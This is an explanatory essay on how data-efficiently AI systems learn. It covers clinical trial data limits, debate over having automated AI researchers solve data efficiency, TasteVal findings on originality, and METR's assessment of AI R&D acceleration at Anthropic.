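Some biological data is expensive to produce but already exists. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades. That is a huge number of examples by human standards, but AlphaFold's data inefficiency hardly mattered, because the structures were already available and people can't work out a protein's shape by studying its sequence, as AlphaFold does.

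It is much harder to learn whether a new drug will work in people. Each clinical trial takes years, and about nine in ten of the drugs that enter trials fail. Some rare diseases have only a few dozen known patients, so no budget could buy a large dataset. This is hard for AI systems that need a lot of data, but it is also hard for people. Human scientists already choose which drugs to test, and most of their choices fail, so matching human data efficiency would not remove the limit. Choosing more informative experiments, the skill that TasteVal measures in AI research, might help more.

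### Asking AI researchers to solve the problem

According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more data-efficient. A reader at Dwarkesh calls this circular, because systems that can't learn as people do would have to discover how people learn. Another reader answers that an inefficient system can find an efficient method if it searches for long enough, so the plan is expensive but not contradictory. The first reader replies that evolution succeeded by producing a different kind of thing instead of scaling up an inefficient one.

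The charge of circularity fails even with that reply. Evolution produced the brain with no feedback except which animals survived. Automated researchers also don't have to scale up their own design, since they can test any architecture or learning rule they can describe. The remaining doubt is practical, because they might not find the right one in a reasonable time.

The economics favour automated researchers. Unlike a valuation of an antique clock, a discovery about learning has to be made only once, and every later model can use it, so even a few billion dollars of wasteful searching could be worth it. The problem also has a clear score, at least in small, cheap tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of TasteVal's problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half. With so few problems this could be chance, but it suggests that a clear score helps. Automated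 researchers would have a clear score for only part of the job, though, because full-scale tests are much slower.

Originality is a more serious worry. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions. Some tuned known recipes and others combined or modified published ideas, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either. Of those, 20 percent tuned known recipes, 72 percent combined published ideas and 8 percent modified them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) finds that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but from a narrower range than people do.

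Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill that TasteVal doesn't test. Anthropic tested something close to it with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. About 60 percent of the time, models picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. If models learn this kind of judgement slowly, a company could try to make up for it with more experience, which would apply amortisation to research as well. Thousands of agents can run more experiments in a month than a person sees in a career, and the company can train the next model on all of them.

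AI already seems to be speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. METR investigated inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the models' benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is much more than the rise in the rate of progress, so either they overestimate its help or something other than their labour limits research.

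According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no sign that a shortage of data would stop progress within 12 months. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) METR adds that it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi includes Patel among the people who have updated their forecasts since the report.

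Models can improve faster without becoming more data-efficient. If Patel is right that models improve mainly because they get better data, Anthropic's AI may be helping the company produce that data faster, which could make the next model more capable. METR saw Anthropic's records of how its data efficiency has changed over time, which would help settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
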